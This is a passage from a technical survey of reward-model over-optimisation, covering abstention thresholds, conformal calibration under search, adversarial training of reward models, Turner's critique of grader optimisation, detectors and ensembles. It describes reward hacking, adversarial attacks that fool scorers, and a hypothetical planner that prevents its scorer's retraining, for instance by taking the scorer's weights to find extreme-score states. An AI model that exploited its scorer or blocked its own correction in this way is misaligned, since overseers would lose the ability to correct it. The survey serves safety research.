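The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, whose score is 0. For two answers scored 1 and 0, people choose the first 58% of the time, the second 21% and neither 21%. If the scores are −2 and −3, they reject both 84% of the time. A planner can therefore abstain when no candidate scores above zero, for example by passing a customer's question to a human agent.

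Rho and Lee tested this by having a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, continue film reviews. A separate sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and a continuation was acceptable if the classifier classified it as positive. As N rose from 1 to 32, the average true reward of best-of-N improved, but the number of unacceptable continuations that the scorer rated above zero grew from 104 to 210.

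Their remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. They first look for hard prompts, on which the scorer rates at most one of 150 answers above zero. Let F(r) be the share of answers to these prompts that score r or less. The threshold τ for N draws then satisfies

F(τ)^N = F(0)

The left side is the chance that all N answers score τ or less, and the right side is the chance that a single answer scores 0 or less. If 0.5% of these answers score above zero, the threshold for N = 32 must be high enough that only about one in 6,400 scores above it. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 at N = 4 to 0.75 at N = 32.

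With two batches of 16 answers and a check after each, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, and the average true reward fell from 0.486 to 0.466. The share of accepted answers that were acceptable rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. (These figures imply about 1,750 accepted answers before the change, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

The outside option measures whether people would accept an answer, not whether the answer resembles the scorer's training data. In the worked example, suppose people reject anything worth less than 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives −0.1 and 0.3 for the ordinary answers and 0.5 for the odd ones. A threshold of 0 removes the weaker ordinary answers and keeps the odd ones. Raising it above 0.3 is worse, because only odd answers can then pass. Stricter thresholds helped in Rho and Lee's experiment because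 higher scores there still tended to mean better answers. The thresholds also depend on the scorer's estimate of how hard a prompt is, so a prompt on which the scorer overrates many answers would not count as hard.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter worked out when an idealised agent should hand control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designer trusts. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule. Values run from 0 to 1. At each step:

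1. The agent takes the most probable world-models until they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95%.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest value under any of these models. It selects the policy whose lowest value is highest, and calls that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates the value X of letting this mentor act in this world.
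4. It draws a positive random number Z, and the mentor acts if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0.

If X is 0.7, Y is 0.4 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the mentor acts with probability (0.7 − 0.4)/2, or 15%. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be one such event, for example a particular kind of accident, and let μ be the true world-model. Let μ_E be a model that agrees with μ until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. Observations made before E cannot favour μ over μ_E, so the agent continues to give μ_E some credence. If β is high enough, the models in step 1 include μ_E, and the lowest value they assign to any policy that causes E is 0. The agent then picks another policy or, if the lowest value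 of every policy is 0, lets the mentor act.

The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model and c is the belief in μ_E as a fraction of w. The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it, provided that recognising it is not too complex for the agent's models. This is a much broader protection than a list of forbidden actions. But if c and w are both 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act for a while at the start.

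The agent is a mathematical ideal, because its beliefs are computable only for very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent needs to match the mentor. The agent also observes its true reward after each action, which a planner with a learned scorer usually cannot.

### Calibrated thresholds and what search does to them

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from labelled cases and guarantees an error rate without assuming how the scorer's errors are distributed. Suppose a designer collects 999 bad answers and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among them. If a new bad answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It beats the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%.

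The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A planner violates this by choosing the new case for its high score. If it draws 100 bad answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer beats the threshold around 60% of the time.

For best-of-N, the designer can repair the guarantee. Suppose a fixed test accepts some of the proposer's answers, and an accepted answer is bad with probability α. The planner draws N answers and returns the highest-scoring one that the test accepts. It can return a bad answer only if at least one of the accepted draws is bad, and there are at most N of these, so

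P(returned answer is bad) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^N ≤ Nα

This bound holds for any scorer because it depends on the number of bad answers among the draws, not on how the planner chooses between them. For N = 100 and a target of 1%, α must be at most 0.0001. To show this with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 30,000 labelled accepted answers with no bad ones, since (1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 30,000. If one answer is bad, the required sample rises to about 47,000.

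Checking the planner's own choices requires much less labelling. About 300 good ones in a row are enough, although the planner would have to generate 30,000 answers to produce them. That result applies only to the current planner, whereas the Nα bound holds for any way of choosing among up to N draws.

The repair is impractical for planners that move much further from the proposer. Here α is now the probability that an answer from the proposer passes the test and is bad. A planner that keeps the best of 8 continuations at each of ten steps can make some answers 1.07 billion times as likely as the proposer does. Keeping its error rate below 1% would require α to be below about 10⁻¹¹. Showing this would take about 320 billion labelled answers without a failure, or 10,000 years of labelling at one answer per second.

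The planner's average density ratio of about 2 million gives a better bound, √(2,000,000·α), but still requires about 60 billion labels. If the planner optimises directly over actions, the ratio has no upper limit, so no number of labels on the proposer's samples would be enough.

### Guarantees for changing data

Some newer methods do not assume exchangeability. They mostly deal with changes in the world, such as new topics or new users, and only one was tested with a search that influences which cases the scorer receives. *Coverage You Can Steer* (Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a search for neural networks that fit on small devices. Training a candidate network takes a lot of compute, so a scorer that needs little compute first predicts its reward. The method adds a margin to the prediction to get an upper bound, and discards the candidate if the bound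 is too low. Each time it trains a network and measures the true reward, it adjusts the margin, widening it if the bound was below the true reward.

User feedback can serve the same purpose. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) adjust an abstention threshold using a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each released answer. They allow an adversary to choose the questions after seeing all earlier rounds. With 1,000 possible thresholds, and ignoring constants, the average error rate could exceed the target by 26 percentage points after 100 rounds and by 2.6 points after 10,000.

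*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses cases where a long-run average is little use, such as a hospital that has agreed to keep errors below 5% at all times. It tests a threshold by placing imaginary bets that the threshold is safe. With a stake of 0.5, each correct released answer multiplies the winnings by 1.025 and each error multiplies them by 0.525, so one error cancels the gains from about 26 correct answers. The system uses a threshold only after the winnings from betting on it pass a set limit. At that stake, with 15 candidate thresholds and a 5% allowance for false certification, reaching the limit takes about 250 correct answers in a row.

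Two other methods certify a threshold before use. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to answer a minimum share of questions as well as keep errors low, since a system can avoid errors by answering almost nothing. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) certifies a separate threshold for each familiar type of data and uses a stricter one for anything else.

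| Method | What it guarantees | What it requires | Tested under search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandimarte and colleagues | The chosen share of bounds is valid in the long run, for any sequence of candidates | True rewards as feedback | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | The average error rate among released answers approaches the target | User feedback on released answers | No |
| Khosravi and Huo | The error rate stays near the target at every moment, with high probability | A correctness check each round, fewer errors at higher confidence, limited drift | No |
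| Liu and colleagues | Few errors and a minimum share of answers, or a refusal to certify | A limited density ratio, and known weights or an exact model of the shift | No |
| Saeed and colleagues | The error rate is below the target for each familiar type of data, with 90% confidence | Calibration and test cases of the same type | No |

A search can break several of these requirements. Khosravi and Huo require answers with higher confidence to be wrong less often. Over-optimisation reverses this at the highest scores, as in the worked example, where every top-scoring answer is bad. No planner in their tests searched for answers that would raise the confidence score, although the tests covered 640 simulated streams of questions, some in deliberately difficult orders, and 10,300 rounds in which the language model kept learning.

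Liu and colleagues' method requires a limit on how much more common any case becomes after the shift. Best-of-N has such a limit, but direct optimisation does not. They also prove that even with this limit, no method can always certify a valid threshold, however much data it has, if the designer doesn't know each kind of case's weight, meaning how much more common it has become. In 1,024 simulated settings their certificates were never wrong, but the method certified a threshold in 583 settings when it was given the weights and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. When they calibrated the method on one set of reading questions, SQuAD, and applied it to another, NewsQA, it certified no threshold.

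Saeed and colleagues offer no guarantee for unfamiliar shifts, and a planner's choices would often create such a shift. With a target error rate of 10%, the error rate under their thresholds exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on shifted data, compared with 9 to 14 for standard conformal prediction sets. They found that distance from familiar data predicted errors poorly, because some unfamiliar tasks were easy and some familiar-looking questions got confident wrong answers. They therefore use distance only to decide which threshold applies.

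The feedback methods of Brandimarte and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues should work better with a search, because their guarantees hold for any sequence of cases. But they correct the threshold only after mistakes, which is acceptable when a mistake wastes a training run but not when it breaks a robot.

In the search for neural networks, the adaptive method kept the share of valid bounds within about 0.001 of every level that Brandimarte and colleagues requested. It also saved 25 to 50% of the training runs with no measured loss of accuracy. A threshold calibrated in the usual way drifted well above and below the requested level, even when it was recalibrated regularly, and in one case discarded the best network.

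This is encouraging for a search that learns as it goes, but it was a mild test. The controller that proposed the networks did no better than random search, so it probably did little to exploit the scorer's errors. The bounds also guard against discarding a good network, whereas a cautious planner has to avoid accepting a bad action. For that, it would need lower bounds on the true reward and the same kind of feedback to keep them valid.

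## The case for retraining the scorer, and the case against maximising its score

Brandimarte and colleagues used each newly measured reward to adjust a threshold. A designer can also use new measurements to retrain the scorer, so that the region where it is accurate grows in the direction of the search. On this view, there is little point in confining the planner to the current region.

### Labelling what the planner finds

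The basic loop has five steps:

1. Train the scorer on the labels collected so far.
2. Let the planner search for high-scoring answers.
3. Ask people to judge a sample of what it returns, usually by comparing each answer with an ordinary one.
4. Add these judgements to the training data and retrain the scorer.
5. Run the planner against the new scorer, and stop when people rate its answers about as highly as the scorer does.

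The loop collects labels where the scorer's errors matter. In the worked example from the first section, a labeller needs 100 labels on average to find one odd answer among the proposer's answers, compared with 1.6 among the choices of best-of-100, because 63% of those choices are odd. But the loop only corrects errors that the planner acts on, and TD-MPC2's planner avoided the overrated actions, which left some errors uncorrected.

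One label per mistake is rarely enough. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison favours the worthless third option 27% of the time. The training loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so a fully trained scorer then rates the third option infinitely far above the first, and the planner picks it. With 23 comparisons instead of one, the chance that most of them favour the wrong option falls below 1%. (Zhu and colleagues' own remedy collects no new labels. It gradually replaces the recorded labels with softer ones based on the model's predictions, so that a rare comparison has little influence.)

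The number of retraining rounds needed depends on how many kinds of mistake the scorer makes. Suppose the odd answers in the worked example come in 20 equally common kinds with slightly different scores, all above 0.8, and correcting one kind doesn't change the scores of the others. An unrestricted planner returns the top-rated kind until the designer corrects it, then moves on to the next. Its true reward stays at 0 for 20 rounds and then jumps to 0.8, which takes 460 labels if each kind needs 23. Best-of-100 improves gradually, and after ten corrections its chance of returning an odd answer has fallen from 63% to 39%. A real scorer would need fewer rounds because correcting one kind would partly correct similar answers, but the designer doesn't know in advance how many kinds remain.

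### Training against an adversary

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this loop. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model, the adversary, to write answers that the target scorer r̂₁ rates highly and a second scorer r̂₂ rates poorly. With both sets of ratings rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adversary's reward is

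r̂₁(y) − λ·r̂₂(y)  if r̂₁(y) > T
a much lower value  otherwise

T is the target's average rating of ordinary answers to the same prompt, and λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 10, an answer that the target rates 1 and the second scorer rates −2 gets 21. An answer that the target rates 3 and the second scorer rates 2 gets −17, since both scorers rate it highly and it may well be good.

They keep an answer if it passes T and its r̂₁ − λ·r̂₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for ordinary answers. Each one becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair, with a better-than-average ordinary answer as the chosen one, so nobody has to label anything. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new scorer from scratch and attack it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

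To check that the attack finds real errors, it was tested on 8-billion-parameter scorers trained on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. An attack counted as a strict success if the target scorer rated the answer above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversary succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while swapping words for synonyms never succeeded. A policy trained against the scorer for three times the optimal length succeeded on only 1.3% of prompts, because many of its answers were still good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Labelling an ordinary planner's output may therefore miss a scorer's worst errors for a long time.

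Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models of the time. The table shows how often each judge preferred the ordinary answer when the attacked model preferred the adversary's.

| Target scorer | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | A weakness the attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
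| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Missing punctuation |

The human figures come from about 50 answers per method. On the Llama-Nemotron attacks, the 405-billion-parameter judge agreed with the human judgements far less often than DeepSeek-R1 did, perhaps because it scored the same answers wrongly as the scorer under attack. Replacing human labels with a language model's could therefore train some of the scorer's errors back into it. Attacks on one scorer transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a new scorer needs its own adversary.

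In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments on real preference data, policies trained against the hardened scorer kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional scorer. In the test with the gold model, the highest gold score rose only slightly, so retraining delayed over-optimisation much more than it raised the best result. The two scorers were nearly equal on a standard accuracy test, at 84.0% for the hardened scorer and 83.3% for the conventional one. Retraining rounds after the second brought minimal gain, and adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the adversary's answers are too alike.

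Hardened training saves human labels but takes more computing time. Conventional training took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the scorer and 192 for the policy. Hardened training took 672 GPU-hours for two adversaries, three scorers and a policy.

The automatic labels also assume that an answer is bad if the second scorer gives it a low score. In the human evaluation, people did not prefer the ordinary answer in about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. If the training pairs contain a similar share, the new scorer learns to underrate some answers that are no worse than ordinary ones. If both scorers overrate the same answer, training does not reward the adversary for producing it, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. When an attack stops working, the designer learns only that the scorer resists that attack. Other researchers are still looking for new ones, including attacks that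 use meaningless text (*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, 2026).

### The plan that nobody has tried

An adversary that writes text can fail in a laboratory without doing harm, whereas the ordinary loop often corrects a mistake only after the planner has acted on it. In the example with 20 kinds of odd answers, the planner returned each kind at least once before anyone corrected it. That is a minor problem if the answers are email drafts, but a serious one if the planner controls machinery and one of the 20 kinds does irreversible harm.

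The objection holds even under generous assumptions. Suppose people judge outcomes correctly but too slowly to judge them all. The designer trains the scorer and the planner in parallel, and the planner pursues only a high score. If the planner learned only by trial and error, people would have a chance to see each new exploit and correct the scorer before the planner came to rely on it. But a planner with a good model of the world can work out a plan unlike anything it has done, predict an enormous score, and carry the plan out, so the harm may be complete before anyone has labelled the outcome.

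Such a planner might also predict that people will retrain the scorer once they see what the planner is doing. The current scorer would give this outcome a low score, because the planner would then stop producing whatever that scorer overrates. Plans that prevent the retraining therefore get higher scores.

For example, the planner might gain access to the scorer's weights, use gradient ascent to find a state of the world with an extreme score, and then look for actions that lead to it. Researchers have done something like this gradient ascent with image classifiers, adjusting an image to maximise the classifier's score for "dog". The result can faintly resemble a Dalmatian, but it is not a picture of a dog.

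More capable scorers may generalise well enough to judge unfamiliar outcomes correctly. People can judge many outcomes they have never seen, especially with time and help, so a model could in principle learn to do the same. But it would have to be right about every outcome the planner can reach, which is much harder than resisting small changes to familiar inputs. A scorer with that much understanding might also need to reason about goals and consequences for itself, which could make it dangerous. The evidence so far is mixed. Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with larger scorers, but Bukharin and colleagues still fooled the 340-billion-parameter model in most cases.

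A more modest hope is that the highest-scoring outcome will be imperfect but still very good. If the odd answers in the worked example were worth 0.75 instead of 0, even an unrestricted planner would lose only 0.05 compared with the best ordinary answers.

The designer could also rate both the planner's actions and their results, and penalise any plan that involves searching for inputs the scorer overrates. But the planner is supposed to look for high-scoring plans, so the designer would have to distinguish legitimate searching from harmful searching. The planner would also gain from any exploit the penalty missed.

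### When a person can judge an unexecuted plan

The natural reply is that people can label plans before anyone carries them out. In an interview on AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, David Lindner described a training method based on this idea. It restricts the agent's own planning by training it myopically, so an action's later results do not add to the reward for that action. An overseer, such as a person, provides the foresight by rewarding plans that look good in the long run. The overseer does not reward plans that people cannot understand, so the agent has little reason to learn one, whether it is an exploit or a good plan.

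Whether this works depends on how much of a plan's effect a person can foresee. A written answer is the easiest case, because a person can read all of it. People usually recognised the adversary's answers as worse without anyone having to act on them. They can usually also judge a short plan made of familiar steps, such as booking a train and then a hotel, before anyone carries it out.

A humanoid robot's plan may consist of 61 numbers for every moment, which nobody can read. A person could instead watch a video of the predicted movement, but a learned model generates that video. If its prediction is wrong, the person approves something that will not happen. Long plans also raise Cohen and Hutter's worry that people may not see where a sequence of actions leads.

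Approval is also a weaker safeguard if the planner can keep submitting plans. Suppose a careful person wrongly approves 5% of bad plans. If the planner submits 20 bad plans, and the person's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. A planner that has learned what this person tends to overlook needs fewer attempts. The person then becomes another scorer for the planner to search against, with the added drawback of having to review every plan instead of a sample.

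AI assistants could help the person check more plans, and more complicated ones. Sceptics ask how an assistant could learn to judge plans more complex and dangerous than any it could safely train on. The usual answer is that the planner faces the same gap, so whatever allows the planner to devise such plans should also allow an assistant to assess them. But an assistant that understands a plan can still have weaknesses. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a helper model is more likely to be exploited if it supplies the training signal that the main system tries to raise than if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. A designer would therefore do better to use an assistant for occasional checks than to train the planner to win the assistant's approval.

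### Turner's argument against searching for the highest score

Retraining and plan approval are both meant to produce a judge that the planner cannot fool. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, think designers should give up this aim. In the system they describe, an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. The grader corresponds to the scorer, and the actor to the proposer and planner combined. They object to "grader optimization", in which the actor mainly or only tries to raise the grader's output.

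Suppose a designer wants diamonds and builds a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. The actor searches for plans with high estimates, which can be plans that make diamonds or plans that mislead the grader. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans, and Turner and Baker expect some of them to fool any grader that people could build. Even if the graders were enhanced humans with 5,000 years to think, some sequence of actions would impair their judgement and make them give a huge estimate. An actor that considers every plan will find the ones that fool the grader, so it suffers from the optimiser's curse in its most extreme form.

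They illustrate this with two versions of a boy whose mother wants him to work hard and behave well. The first cares about her evaluation of his conduct, and the second cares about working hard and behaving well. The two act alike until the first boy notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates his plans more highly if they take him near the gym. As he becomes more intelligent, he finds stranger ways to raise her rating that have nothing to do with school, while the second boy has no reason to look for them.

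Turner and Baker observe that an easier goal doesn't seem to help, because a superintelligent actor that searched a large enough space of real-world plans would also exploit a grader for planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses. They blame a design in which one part of the system tries to deceive another and both parts use the designer's computation.

They consider several repairs. The grader could become more intelligent along with the actor, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but they argue that this no longer holds when the actor knows how the grader works and targets its weaknesses. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. The actor could instead accept any plan that scores above a high threshold, but many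 of the plans that pass may be exploits. Another option is a quantilizer, but they ask where a suitable proposer and cut-off would come from.

The argument against grader-optimizers allows designers to use a scorer in training, and it does not concern actors that tamper with the grader's hardware. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, because a high rating is not their goal. In a later restatement, Turner does apply the argument to agents whose goal is an overseer's approval, if they can choose from a wide range of actions.

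### Can a capable agent avoid the search?

In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that planning may be too effective for developers to give up, in which case somebody has to find out how to make it safe. Wei Dai argued that an AI that searches for the best plan would outcompete one with equal resources that does not. Turner thinks the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan has to protect its judgement from every deceptive one. He does not object to planning as such. He said that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work is thinking of good candidates.

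The worked example supports Turner if the proposer is good. Best-of-3 has an expected true reward of 0.728, close to the maximum of 0.749 at five draws. But if only one in a million of the proposer's plans were any good, three draws would almost never include one, and the agent would need a larger search or a much better proposer. Wei Dai also pointed out that people, who search this modestly, still talk themselves into cults and harmful ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner accepted that people sometimes fall for such ideas, but noted that other people had often designed the ideas to win them over.

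Several commenters discussed whether sampling a plan from a good generator differs from searching for the best plan. One suggested that the brain works like an image generator steered by a classifier, starting with plausible plans and shifting them towards those likely to succeed. Another derived that such sampling is equivalent to maximising a score with a penalty for leaving the generator's distribution, as in the KL-penalised planner described earlier. This equivalence holds for a whole distribution of plans, not for the single best plan. A third commenter said that sampling a 600-token essay in praise of a company from GPT-3 would probably give a reasonable essay, whereas searching for the best-rated text might return the word "good" 600 times.

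This is a real difference, but it does not make sampling safe. The KL-penalised planner in the worked example also samples, and with β = 0.05 it returns an odd answer about half the time. Sampling gives less protection the more strongly the score pulls the samples away from the proposer.

The alternative, training an agent to value diamonds directly, can instil the wrong value. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for them, it may come to value pictures, and a capable planner will then produce them in enormous numbers. Those who share Turner's view answer that values need not be perfect, because an agent doesn't want to find the flaws in its own values and will try to keep them stable. But it can still run into those flaws when it searches for something else. For example, an agent that runs diamond factories and wants to save energy may find a process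 that adds impurities, and must then decide whether the product still counts as diamond. The more it gains from each small saving, the more often it will face such borderline cases.

Turner's alternative also keeps the scorer if developers use one to train the agent. The agent can learn to exploit that scorer during training, as Zhao and colleagues' model did with the bare reply "Solution". But the scorer only has to be accurate on what the agent tries in training, which people can label, and not on every plan the agent could imagine. The agent's behaviour in situations it never met in training depends on how well its values generalise, which raises the same doubt as the scorer's ratings did.

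## Can a test for unfamiliar actions withstand the search?

Pessimism and abstention both rely on a detector, a test that flags doubtful scores, and leave the scorer's mistakes uncorrected. People who prefer to retrain the scorer, or to stop maximising its score, can object that the detector makes mistakes too. A planner that searches for the highest-scoring answer the detector accepts will tend to find the bad answers that the detector misses.

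### A detector in the worked example

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the odd answers in the worked example and wrongly rejects 5% of the ordinary ones. Of all the proposer's answers, 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% are odd and pass, while 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% are ordinary and pass. Odd answers therefore make up about 0.106% of the accepted answers, compared with 1% before. If the planner returns the highest-scoring of N accepted answers,

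P(odd answer) = 1 − (1 − 0.00106)^N

| N | Odd answer, no detector | Odd answer, with detector | True reward, no detector | True reward, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0.723 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.1% | 0.293 | 0.719 |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 65.4% | 0.000 | 0.276 |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The detector helps a moderate search. The best N rises from 5 to 8, and the highest expected true reward rises from 0.749 to 0.792. But expected true reward still declines as the search grows larger. If a detector misses a fraction m of the odd answers, the planner reaches the same risk after drawing about 1/m times as many candidates, so this detector delays the decline by a factor of ten.

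A detector that caught 99.9% of overrated answers would delay over-optimisation by a factor of a thousand. That may be enough for best-of-N, but the step-by-step planner described earlier could make an answer a billion times as likely as the proposer did. If a planner can build any answer, the detector causes no delay, because the planner can go straight to an odd answer that passes. The detector and the scorer together are still a fixed scorer, which now overrates 0.1% of the proposer's answers instead of 1%.

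### What would remove the failure

A detector with no misses would remove the failure, but a designer could hardly confirm that it had none. If the detector caught 300 unusual answers in a row, the designer could conclude only that its miss rate is probably below 1%, and collecting those answers would take about 30,000 of the proposer's samples.

Misses are also harmless if the bad answers that pass score lower than the good ones. Suppose the odd answers had varied scores and the detector missed only those scored below 0.8. Best-of-N would then return an ordinary answer whenever it had drawn one worth 0.8. Misses unrelated to the score can still do harm, because a random tenth of the odd answers would include some with top scores, and a large search would find them.

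A cap on the search is easier to enforce. To keep the chance of an odd answer below 1%, the planner can compare at most nine accepted answers. It could also return the first accepted answer and ignore the scores. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, calculate what such a planner loses when every answer is either good or bad. Let s be the share of the proposer's answers that are good and a the share that the test accepts. Let J be the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. Compared with a policy that returns only good answers,

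loss = (1 − s)·(1 − (s/a)·J)

If we count ordinary answers as good, s is 0.99, a is 0.9415 and J is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The loss is 0.00106, the share of odd answers among the accepted ones. This risk stays the same however many answers the planner draws before one passes. But the planner can no longer prefer the answers worth 0.8 to those worth 0.4, so its expected true reward is only 0.599.

Testing a small search and extrapolating is not a reliable way to find the right cap. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an imperfect verifier affects best-of-N and rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until an answer passes. It proves that the results of a light search generally cannot predict those of a heavy one, because a heavy search depends on the very highest scores, which a light search rarely reaches. The table above could be extended to any N only because the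 example fixes the miss rate and the scores in advance.

### Why detection might be easier than scoring

A model has to find any mistakes in a mathematical proof to score it, but a detector can flag the proof as unlike the training data without following the argument. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the penalty caught a long, wrong answer that had a high score, probably because the answer ignored the required format, which can be detected without checking the sum.

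A detector can also be useful even if it rejects many ordinary answers. If one caught 99.9% of the odd answers and rejected half of the ordinary ones, best-of-1,000 would return an odd answer only 2% of the time, though it would need about twice as many draws. A scorer can't be made safer in the same way, because lowering every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

Some earlier experiments support this optimism. The HALT detector of Kidambi and colleagues kept working while the planner improved its policy against it. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers stood out in InfoRM's features across four language models, but this was before they added the distance to the planner's objective, so the result is weaker evidence about a planner that also optimises for a small distance.

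Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, agree that novelty need not be hard to recognise, but they object to detectors that rely on the features or the uncertainty of a model trained for another task. They trained an image classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image of the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features.

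They also tested four larger image models. On difficult test sets, even a linear classifier trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar images could not fully separate them by their features. Keeping only the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis detector by over 10 percentage points on average, but choosing those features required examples of the kind of unfamiliar image being detected. Features that helped detect one kind made other kinds harder to detect.

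Reward models could well have the same weakness. Training does not push a scorer to encode a property that had no effect on the preferences in its data, and a planner may later produce answers that are strange in that respect. InfoRM is even designed to discard such information. This seems to help it detect repetition and excessive caution, but it could hide other faults.

The best detector can also change with the domain, and a detector that works in one domain may rank inputs the wrong way round in another. *SABRE* (2026), a system for models that process images and text, addresses this by using three language-model agents to choose among several detectors. It matches the best detector in domains where a single one is enough. It handles a change of domain, which is a milder problem than a planner that selects answers because they pass the test.

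### Errors that every scorer shares

A test based on disagreement among scorers seems harder to exploit, because a bad answer passes only if all the scorers make the same error. Coste and colleagues concluded in 2023 that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-N. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less hopeful after experiments that used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels.

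They trained five base language models that differed only in random seed, then made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But two reward models with different base models chose different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time, so their errors were at least partly independent. With the largest reward models, the best-of-n summaries beat the starting model's summaries in 90% of comparisons when the ensemble's members had different base models, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used.

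Reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model and exposed five faults that all the members of the ensemble rewarded. About half of an assistant's answers came to contain lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer stretches of the original. When the members rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that all the members can extend the same pattern far from the data. For example, if slightly longer summaries tend to win in the data, every member may give a very long one a high score.

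The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues' ensembles also needed a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, and their gold model could not detect errors it shared with the scorers.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that disagreement cannot detect a shared error, however many scorers there are. Let q be the true quality of an answer and e_j the error of scorer j. For any function h of the answer,

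score_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

The scores are the same whether the true quality is q or q + h. Comparing the scorers with each other can't distinguish the two cases, so the designer needs outside evidence, such as a label.

The paper also measures how much independent information an ensemble contains. If J scorers have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the same as for

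J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent scorers. In one test, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the judges have no constant bias, a search over K candidates overstates the quality of its choice on average by at most

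σ·√(2·log K / J_eff)

An ensemble equivalent to 1.5 judges therefore has the same limit at K = 1,000 as a single judge has at K = 100. Adding judges postpones the problem to a larger K, much as the detector did in the worked example. But the figure of 1.5 may be too low, because the test measured quality with another learned judge. The paper shows that random errors in such a reference look exactly like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

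A second test used five judges, 32 candidate answers and 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one judge. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, was correct 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for averaging, a difference that chance could easily explain. The proposer was correct in only 3% of attempts, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from pessimism.

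Averaging has theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the average score is close enough to the true reward on the base model's answers, gains in the score carry over to the true reward. Averaging brings the score closer to the true reward when the scorers' errors cancel, but it does not remove an error that all the scorers share.

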